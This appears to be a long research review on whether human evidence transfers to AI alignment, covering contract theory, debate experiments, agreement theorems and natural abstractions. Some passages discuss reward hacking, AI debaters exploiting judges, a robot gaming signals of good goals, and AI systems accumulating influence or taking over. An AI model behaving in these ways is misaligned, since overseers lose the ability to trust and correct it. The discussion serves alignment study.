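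*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes this a separate condition. A contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so a designer should measure the response instead of assuming it. The paper also treats memory, reputation and continued identity as things a designer can adjust, whereas an employer usually can't control what an employee remembers. An assistant that forgets everything overnight may have little reason to protect its reputation.

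The evidence on this condition is mixed. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) modelled an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computing effort to spend. They worked out the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share, then let simple learning algorithms play both sides, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted strategies. This is good support for applying the theory to programs built to maximise a payment, but such programs meet the hardest condition by design.

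Language models don't meet this condition so clearly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which models playing employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust, and came closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more. In a shopping task, however, a model's earlier training could override what its user wanted. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder when success would fund an outcome they had ranked high. A prize can motivate an agent only if it matters to the agent, and a consistent ranking evidently isn't enough to show that it does.

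#### Rewards as contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with the reward function used to train an AI. A complete contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's by specifying the agent's pay for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Reward designers face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race.

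If the problems are parallel, solutions to the human one might also work for AI. One economic result is that a strong reward for whatever is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. For example, it may be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, which can lead the teacher to drill pupils for the test and neglect creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI may also need weaker rewards for measurable tasks, such as driving fast, so that it doesn't neglect tasks that are harder to measure, such as making room for other drivers.

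The warning about strong rewards fits the robot that hid its mess behind a neat front row, but before weakening the measured reward, its designer would have to give it some other reason to do the work. A fixed salary works for teachers because many of them care about teaching, or fear losing their jobs if they do none. A robot that wanted only a high score would have no reason to tidy if every result earned the same score.

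Another idea comes from how employers sort job applicants. If education is much harder for less able workers, an employer can offer graduates a higher wage, and only the able will find the degree worth getting. Similarly, a robot gives up more by letting a human overrule its choices when its goals differ more from the human's. A robot's willingness to ask for guidance might therefore be a sign of good goals. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves point out that a robot could exploit this by asking often about choices where it already agrees with people and not about the rest.

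In their best-known example, someone pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. The worker knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract. So the fact that people behave well under short, vague contracts doesn't by itself show that a robot would.

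Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose writing the missing customs into the reward, because there are too many and they depend on the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, the vase may not matter, unless those people consider it sacred. An AI would have to work out what the surrounding community expects, as a worker does. That part of the problem looks much easier than it did in 2018, since language models trained on human text can usually explain why one shouldn't break a vase. But a model that knows this may not act on it partway through a task.

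A possible objection to the comparison is that employees have their own goals, whereas an AI gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the stated reward may still differ from what the designer wants, which is enough to create a conflict of interest. Their reply assumes that the AI pursues its stated reward, which Turner has come to doubt. But if training produces some other goal, the conflict remains, and the designer knows less about the AI's goal than an employer knows about employees' goals, since an employer can safely assume that employees want money.

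#### Whether smarter agents are worse agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses evidence about humans to argue against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worries that AI systems trained on easily measured goals will gradually take influence away from people. Hanson says economists have studied unfaithful agents at length and haven't found that smarter ones are more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse by picking abler ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is different has to show why.

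Carlier and Davidson looked for models that resemble the child's situation. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The infinitely clever agents that Hanson mentions usually work for equally clever principals. Economists also tend to assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave them the example of a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide emissions without knowing that the agent could achieve this through a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. The model would immediately predict disaster, and Garrett thought this might be why economists pay little attention to such cases.

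The shortage of catastrophes in economic models is weak evidence that clever agents are safe, because it reflects which cases economists have chosen to study. Hanson is right that ability alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. His young ruler may well do better with able ministers, but a real child ruler also has relatives, rival ministers and perhaps courts to restrain a minister. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AI systems they can't hold to an agreement, but this is reassuring only if people notice the problem while they can still stop.

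Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that Hanson had misunderstood the concern. AI systems might extract only ordinary gains from each task, as human agents do, but collectively become rich and influential enough to win a later conflict with people. A theory about whether agents shirk doesn't cover how they later use their gains.

Copying could make these gains smaller or larger. If an AI system demands too much, its employer may be able to run an identical or competing system instead. But Hanson says agents are harder to manage when they can coordinate easily, and copies of one system might coordinate very easily. Evidence from human labour markets can't settle which effect is stronger, because human workers can't be copied.

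### Letting people play the AI

The inductive form can also guide an experiment. If people can't yet test a safety method on advanced AI, they can test it with a human in the AI's role. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed testing the debate method this way in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019).

In debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best way to win. The method could work even when the debaters know far more than the judge, because each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes in terms the judge can follow. If judges are too biased, though, training could teach the debaters to exploit those biases.

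AI systems in 2019 couldn't hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using human debaters. Only the debaters would differ between the experiment and the eventual application. The judge would be human in both, which makes the inference from one to the other safer.

They say a fair test would need experimenters who know the true answer, a plausible false answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and a judge who can check a few facts. The liar must also not reveal the lie through human cues such as tone of voice, eye contact or the time it takes to invent a story.

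Irving and Askell gave a small example of how this argument can fail. Two debaters see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel from each debater. In informal games the honest player usually won. But a judge could also ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to keep up. An AI might invent details as fast as it reports real ones, so a win that depends on this trick wouldn't carry over to AI debaters.

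Experts also rarely practise lying. If honesty wins only because the liars are unskilled, the experiment provides little evidence about AI systems that have trained for millions of rounds.

#### Human debaters against GPT-4

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a larger version of the experiment. They used hard questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters had read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Most of the 19 participants were students from New York University's debate team.

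Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both methods with GPT-4 as the expert. The table gives the share of sessions in which the human judge chose correctly.

| Expert | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Judges also stated how confident they were. Their score was

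log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the right answer at the end and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Tossing a coin at the start would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in the human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where long sessions and confident mistakes cost them more than they gained.

Debate helped when the debaters were human experts, although the evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.04), and made no detectable difference when they were GPT-4. Anyone who inferred from the human result that debate would also work with the AI systems of 2023 would have been wrong.

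Michael and colleagues attribute this to skill. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). It also quoted less evidence, repeated itself and seldom engaged with its opponent. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more capable AI debaters to resemble the students, making debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

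That is a plausible reading, but the students differed from GPT-4 in more than skill. They had learned the same conventions as the people judging them, and they all worked in the same group for months. Testing a prediction about later AI systems can separate these explanations, which the experiment alone can't do.

#### What happened with better AI debaters

The prediction about consultancy has held up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and made more mistakes as a result.

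Later studies with human judges also support debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed statements about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, 8.6 per cent of judgements changed from right to wrong after an AI debate, compared with 22.9 per cent after a session with one AI consultant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

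The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above what guessing between two answers would achieve. When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was also well within chance. Panels of people did better. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

These results are better evidence about gaps in ability than the 2023 experiment is. In that experiment, the students knew more than their judges because they had read a story, and the judges could have closed that gap by reading it too. Part of the benefit may have come from finding quotations in the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrank in earlier studies when the judge could see the passage. Carro and colleagues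 gave their debaters no hidden text, only a stronger model, and people still benefited. It is not yet known whether people would benefit against a debater much more persuasive than Opus 4.5.

Human weaknesses will probably matter more as the debaters improve. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining debates with known answers in which one side deliberately uses rhetorical strategies that may sway a judge. Irving and Askell expected research on human judges to stay useful because AI methods would change and people wouldn't. They were right about that, but dishonest debaters can also keep exploiting weaknesses that don't change.

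#### Replacing the judge as well

A company that trains a model on millions of debates can't have a person judge each one, so it will want AI judges. Using them extends the original inference to a setting with no humans, where the results vary. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop was less certain. These models began with much higher scores than the humans and had less room to improve. But the many other settings in the study also showed no consistent benefit.

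Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason. They had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, while a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing.

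This is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. But if it is right, a pair must meet two conditions for debate to work, whether its members are humans or machines, and researchers can measure both before relying on debate. That makes the hypothesis more useful than another average accuracy figure for deciding where else debate will work. A theorist might even try to use it as a premise in a deductive argument.

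Another difficulty is that debaters can adapt to their judge during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that AI systems trained through debate were less prone to exploit flaws in their rewards than systems given standard training with AI feedback. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence of this effect, but they also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Students who debate for a few months have much less opportunity to discover ways to exploit a judge.

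### How human-like an AI has to be

Every inductive inference in these experiments assumes some likeness between humans and AI. Yudkowsky, who pictures humans as a tiny dot on the map of possible minds, has long warned against this assumption. For example, someone might expect an AI to return a favour because a person would, even though the AI's design may not make it do so.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, applies a similar thought to machine learning. In the summary that Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives, the argument runs as follows:

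1. Current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. The world that such a system wants most would be practically worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent system would be able to take over and create the world it wants.

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is unsure about the first step. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to act as assistants, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, and training can build on them. Evolution couldn't make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of genes. Researchers who look inside current models often find concepts that people recognise, though Carlsmith admits that these may be easier to notice than strange ones.

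Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat every disturbing thing a model does as evidence of an alien mind should count ordinary good behaviour as evidence too. That is fair, although good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a system that can recognise the test. He still finds some models' private reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look very strange if we understood them.

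Carlsmith's main reply is that safe motives needn't be human. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that pursues its long-term goals to the extreme, where even a small flaw could be disastrous. Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to do things like deceive people or escape their control. Such a system would reject the action itself, and its refusal only has to work in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this to a program that sorts photographs. The program may be reliable enough to use even if someone can alter a picture to make it commit an error no human would.

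The comparison is weaker for a system that searches for ways around its own rules. An AI with a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that its refusals happen not to cover, whereas a photograph doesn't search for the program's weaknesses. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He also acknowledges that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and says that relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans is extremely dangerous.

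If Carlsmith is right, an AI could be safe without supporting the inductive form of the argument. It might refuse to lie for reasons that no person would recognise, and then we couldn't use experiments on honest people to predict when it would stop refusing. We would have to study the AI itself, or prove something that didn't depend on its reasons.

Learning from human text is a good reason to expect a model to understand what a vague instruction leaves out, as the worker with the boxes did. It is a weaker reason to expect the model to care, because an actor can play an honest man convincingly without being honest. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a value without holding it, but he thinks training is more likely to attach a motive to a concept if the system has it early. Nobody knows how much this raises the likelihood.

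One research programme tries to build the missing similarity into AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, AI systems that are sufficiently like humans probably can too. The author takes people's inborn social and moral drives as a possible model for an AI's motives. Giving an AI such drives would put the inductive form on a much firmer basis, but the author describes working out what code would produce them as an unsolved problem. The AI would also share human failings, including the tendency to abuse great power.

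## When two reasoners must come to agree

One might expect two people who honestly share what they know to end up with the same beliefs, and hope for the same from a person and an AI. The theorem behind this hope is one candidate for the deductive form of the transfer argument. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current estimates of the chance of some event are common knowledge between them, then those estimates are equal. A common prior means that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The theorem holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

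### What common knowledge requires

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann formalizes this by dividing the possible states of the world, separately for each person, into groups of states that the person can't tell apart. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true state by a series of moves, each between two states in the same group for either person.

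Suppose, for example, that a parcel is equally likely to be in any of nine warehouse bays, and that bays 3 and 4 are damp. The supervisor's delivery note shows only whether the parcel is in bays 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. The robot's scanner shows only whether it is in bays 1 to 4, in bays 5 to 8 or in bay 9. Each knows how the other's source works. The parcel is in bay 1, so the supervisor puts the chance that it is in a damp bay at 1/3 (one bay out of three), and the robot puts it at 1/2 (two out of four).

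The supervisor and the robot already know each other's estimates. The supervisor knows that the scanner must show bays 1 to 4. The robot knows that her estimate is 1/3 whether her note shows bays 1 to 3 or 4 to 6. But the estimates aren't common knowledge. As far as the robot knows, the parcel could be in bay 4. If it were, the supervisor couldn't rule out bay 5, where the robot's estimate would be 0. The chain continues to bay 9, so they can disagree without contradicting the theorem. Aumann makes the same point with a four-state example.

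To prove that the two estimates must be equal, suppose they are common knowledge, and consider all the reachable states together. These states form complete groups, each containing the states that the supervisor can't tell apart, and her estimate is the same number q in every group. The chance of the event across all the reachable states is an average of these estimates, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, it equals the robot's estimate r, so q = r.

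### Reaching agreement by talking

The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such reasoners always reach agreement if they take turns announcing their estimates and there are finitely many states. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the listener's rule, which is to discard every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. The conversation in the warehouse goes as follows.

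| Announcement | Bays it removes | Reason | Bays left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Robot: 1/2 | 5, 6 | It would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Supervisor: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Robot: 1/3 | None | They now agree | 1 to 3 |

The supervisor says 1/3 both times, but only the second announcement changes the robot's estimate. If her note had shown bays 4 to 6, she would have learned from the robot's answer that the parcel was in bay 4 and become certain that it was getting wet. Because she repeats 1/3 instead, the robot can rule out bay 4. It then adopts her estimate, whereas two people haggling over a price might have settled in between.

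Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of announcements could begin a rational conversation, as long as nobody claims certainty and is then contradicted. In one of their examples, an expert keeps saying 3/4 and a listener keeps saying 1/4, until the listener suddenly switches to 3/4. So if a person and an AI keep contradicting each other in a transcript, an auditor can't conclude from the numbers alone that either is reasoning badly.

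Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the supervisor and the robot each see one of two fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both will say 1/2 however many times they exchange estimates, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, each reasoner's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The coins fail this condition because seeing one is useful only to someone who also knows the other.

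### How much talk it takes

A conversation that is sure to end could still take longer than a lifetime. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began by conjecturing that this is why honest, rational people disagree, but his 2005 results pointed the other way. He considered approximate agreement, in which the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Two reasoners with a common prior who announce their estimates in turn will reach it after at most

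1 / (δε²) messages.

Two reasoners need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 0.25 of each other with a probability of at least 0.75, and at most 1,000 to bring them within 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9. These bounds don't depend on how much each reasoner knows.

The proof tracks the square of each estimate, averaged over all the states. After a message, the average square of the listener's new estimate exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. While the estimates differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, this average squared difference is more than δε². Since the average square can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps. In the warehouse, the average square rises from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27, and then the two agree.

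The reasoners can still reach agreement without announcing exact numbers, if each says only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to what a neutral listener would have concluded from the conversation so far. Aaronson proves that this takes at most about 3,000 times as many messages, and he didn't try to make that factor small. He also shows that some questions require at least roughly log(1/ε) bits, whatever the method.

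The probability 1 − δ is measured by the reasoners' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong, they may disagree far more often than they expected. The bound also covers only the number of messages, not the computation needed to produce each one. If the state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an ideal reasoner has to keep track of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Aaronson found a way to imitate ideal reasoners by sampling states, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on the number of facts. But it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that the method isn't practical.

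### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this work to N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree on M objectives. An objective f gives every state of a task a score between 0 and 1, for example for honesty or privacy. The agents may start with different priors. They exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

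P( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is agent i's estimate of the score, based on its own prior and everything it has learned.

Nayebi's procedure has the agents talk until some single prior is compatible with what all of them believe. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's theorem. If the largest task has D states, ideal reasoners need at most

O( MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²) ) messages.

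The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. Nayebi also gives three lower bounds, in bits. In these, Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor", ν is a minimum distance between the agents' priors, and D is the number of states in the smallest task.

| Conversations covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | Ω( MN² log(1/ε) ) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they began | Ω( MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) ) |
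| Those that first find a common prior in a standard way, with each bit shifting the odds by at most a fixed factor | Ω( MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) ) |

The factor D is a serious obstacle because a task that takes 40 yes-or-no facts to describe has about a trillion states. Nayebi concludes from the factor M that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. He recommends that people agree on a short list of objectives, or decide which matter most.

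The advice is sensible, but the conclusion about human values needs a further premise. The bound grows in proportion to M, so the bound for a thousand values is only a thousand times the bound for one. It becomes impractically large if the number of separate values is itself astronomical, as in Nayebi's example of one value for every state of a large task. The theorem doesn't show that humans have that many separate values. Human values have to fit inside a human brain, which suggests that even a very long list of them would follow from a much smaller amount of information.

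The proof of the general bound in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) also relies on unrelated objectives. For each objective, every agent holds a new private number, and all the agents must agree on a scaled total. Learning about one objective doesn't help with the next, whereas someone who learns that a friend hates lying can guess a good deal about the friend's other values. The factor of N², where N is the number of agents, looks too high even for this example. The agents could send rounded numbers to one member, who would add them up and send back the total, and the amount of communication would then grow only slightly faster than N. This makes no difference with one person and one AI.

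Agents with limited computing power may do much worse. Nayebi considers two that share a prior, need to agree on one objective only to within 0.5, half the time, and have to imitate ideal reasoners only loosely. His upper bound on the number of steps they need is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to one method, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take that long. He also proves that when agents learn about each other's priors by sampling, they may need at least about 1/ν samples to find a difference of size ν, so a difference of one in a million can take a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that some flaws in an AI's objectives will always escape notice in large tasks. He therefore wants overseers to concentrate on the most dangerous situations instead of checking everything equally.

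### Agreement without full Bayesian reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the ideal reasoner with one that people can build. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor has information that the model doesn't, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns giving predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, and later they learn the outcome.

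Neither has to have a prior. Each has to be "conversation calibrated", which is a condition on their record over many days. Take all the days on which the doctor said 40 per cent and the model then replied 60 per cent. The patient should turn out to have the disease on 60 per cent of those days, and the same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round of the conversation. If both meet this condition, then over a long enough period they agree within

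1 / (δε²) rounds

on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days. This is Aaronson's bound again, and their final predictions are also more accurate than the ones they started with. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to. They can't do this for the doctor, so the doctor's calibration remains an assumption.

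The method needs many similar cases and a known outcome for each. It suits medical diagnosis much better than a question that comes up once, such as whether a new AI system will turn against its developers if they give it control of a power grid. For single questions, Collina and colleagues instead assume Bayesian reasoners with a common prior.

Later work tries to get more out of the conversation. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) keeps the two parties talking for a fixed number of rounds, even after they agree, because the round in which they agree may vary from day to day. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines parties who take turns naming the action they think best. They can exchange arbitrarily many bits even when a short conversation of another kind would have found the best action. The benefit of their agreement can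 also shrink exponentially as the necessary conversation gets longer.

### Whether people and AI systems meet the conditions

People who respect each other still disagree about politics after years of argument, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must often fail between humans. Aumann wondered whether the failing condition was the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, and Aumann thought that stubborn disagreement might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. But he also pointed out that people may disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

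Aaronson describes how Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend the common prior. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers, then they shared a prior before they met those teachers, and what the teachers told them was just more evidence. Far enough back, only their genes could explain a difference in priors, and it is hard to see why people should trust an opinion more because their own genes produced it. Econlib quotes Cowen and Hanson as saying that merely knowing someone's opinion provides a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

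An AI's priors come from its training. Nayebi suggests that models trained largely on human text may, on average, have priors close to ours. That is plausible for everyday questions, but an average can hide large differences about rare events. Two copies of one model that have been given different documents are probably closer to a common prior than any two people are. The theorem may therefore describe agreement between AI systems better than agreement between an AI and a person.

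Honest reports matter just as much. Suppose the parcel is in bay 4, which is damp, and the robot says 0 when it should say 1/2. The supervisor's note shows bays 4 to 6, so she concludes that the parcel is in bay 5 or 6 and lowers her estimate to 0. They now appear to agree that the parcel is dry. If the parcel had been in bay 1, she would have caught the lie, because her note would have ruled out every bay where the robot could honestly say 0. People also argue for fun or hide what they think, but the supervisor may know a colleague well enough to notice.

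People also don't update as the theorem requires. Aaronson imagines Bob saying that there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying that the chance is 90 per cent. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Hardly anyone expects this when they argue. In a talk about this work, Nayebi said that game theory describes real people badly but suits perfectly rational agents very well.

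A more capable AI would solve only half of this problem. To learn from the robot's estimate, the supervisor has to know what the robot would have estimated in every other bay. She can manage that for a scanner with three readings, but not for a system that draws on millions of documents and reasons in ways she can't follow. The AI may be able to predict her well, but that only helps the AI learn from her. With conversation calibration, she no longer has to work out what the AI has seen, but her own predictions still have to be calibrated.

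Strict common knowledge is also hard to achieve. If a message might get lost, the sender can't be sure that it arrived, the receiver can't be sure that the sender got the confirmation, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* mentions weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, that researchers developed for cases like this. The difficulty seems a smaller obstacle than the others, because Aaronson, Nayebi, and Collina and colleagues all require only approximate agreement.

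### Why agreeing on facts leaves goals open

Suppose the supervisor and the robot agree that there is a 1/3 chance that the parcel is getting wet. Moving it would cost her 2 dollars of working time, and a wet parcel would cost her 30 dollars, so the expected damage is 10 dollars and she wants it moved. The robot would lose 2 points for the delay and 3 points for a wet parcel. Its expected loss from leaving the parcel alone is only 1 point, so it doesn't move it. Exchanging estimates would not change this, because neither has information that the other lacks.

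Nayebi deals with this by treating the goal itself as something to estimate. In the 2025 version, he says the AI is to align on a function "that the human already internally prefers". If this function, f, measures how satisfied the supervisor would be, she and the robot can use the exchange to agree that moving the parcel would score 0.9 and leaving it 0.6. Her goal is then a fact that both can have evidence about. People often can't describe exactly what they want but recognise it when they see it, and the framework allows for this because the agents only have to be able to evaluate f, not write it down.

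But the robot could accept both scores, and so know what she wants, yet still leave the parcel where it is because it doesn't share her goal. Nayebi's set-up assumes that the agents are trying to cooperate, which matters more for the upper bound than for the lower ones. The upper bound gives no protection against an AI that understands its instructions but pursues different goals. The lower bounds would still apply even to a perfectly willing AI, because it has to find out what people want.

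In a version by Collina and colleagues, the doctor and the model name treatments instead of probabilities. Both choose the treatment that is best according to the doctor's utility function, and they agree within 1/(δε) rounds on most days. A hospital could check from the record whether the model's predictions were calibrated without knowing its motives, which is better than having to trust it. But the guarantee allows the two to keep disagreeing on a fraction δ of days, and those could be the days that matter most.

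## When two minds share the same concepts

The agreement theorems assume that the supervisor and the robot mean the same thing by "damp". People can usually assume this of one another. A toddler who hears the word "cup" three or four times will soon use it for cups she has never seen. In a room with 20 objects, a new word could stand for any of 2²⁰ (about a million) collections of objects. If an example tells the toddler only whether the word applies to one object, she can't rely on it to rule out more than half of the remaining meanings, so three examples could still leave about 130,000. She must have started with only a few candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer from such cases that a child narrows down the possible meanings almost entirely before she hears the word. The adult who teaches her must divide the world in much the same way, or the child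 would often guess wrong.

An AI might divide the world into different concepts than we do. The theorems about world models show at most that a capable agent knows how likely various events are, and two agents can both know this but store it in quite different variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the same point about scientific theories, which can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what lies behind the observations.

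### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth thinks that capable minds will mostly end up with the same concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes his hypothesis in two parts. The first is that our physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. A litre of air, for example, contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room who is deciding whether to open a window needs to know little more than the temperature. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. In a short overview of the idea, Wentworth adds that something like the first part must often be true, or science wouldn't work the way it does.

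The hypothesis matters for safety because people give instructions in terms of their own concepts. If it is true, developers don't have to teach a capable AI what a person or a tree is, only find out which of its internal variables stands for one. If it is false, an AI could predict people extremely well and still have no variable for "injury" that an order to avoid injuries could refer to.

### Natural latents

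Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one reasoner's concept must be available to another. Suppose the supervisor and the robot both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of results. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, Λ for the supervisor and M for the robot. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

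- **Mediation:** once she knows Λ, neither part tells her anything more about the other, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).
- **Redundancy:** she can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If the robot's variable M meets just the first condition, anyone who knows M can work out Λ. Suppose M has the value m. The two parts are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. But they are always equal, because both equal Λ. If two independent quantities could each take more than one value, they would sometimes differ, so each can have only one possible value. Each value of M therefore fixes the value of Λ.

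The supervisor can't get this guarantee without redundancy. The robot might use a raw record of X₁ as its hidden variable. The first condition allows this, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. The guarantee has to cover every possible robot, including this one, so Λ must be computable from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂. If the robot's variable is also a natural latent, the supervisor and the robot can each compute the other's variable, and the two concepts differ only in how their values are labeled.

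#### Flipping a coin

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure the failure of redundancy by ε, the entropy that remains in Λ after someone has seen only one part. If the robot's variable still mediates exactly, then

H(Λ | M) ≤ 2ε.

If it mediates only approximately, its own error adds to the right-hand side.

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. The supervisor draws a coin without knowing its type and flips it many times. Given the type, the flips are independent, so the type meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how many flips count as one part. Before any flips, she has 1 bit of uncertainty about the type.

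| Flips in each part | Uncertainty after seeing one part (ε) | Most uncertainty the robot's variable can leave (2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits | 0.0054 bits |

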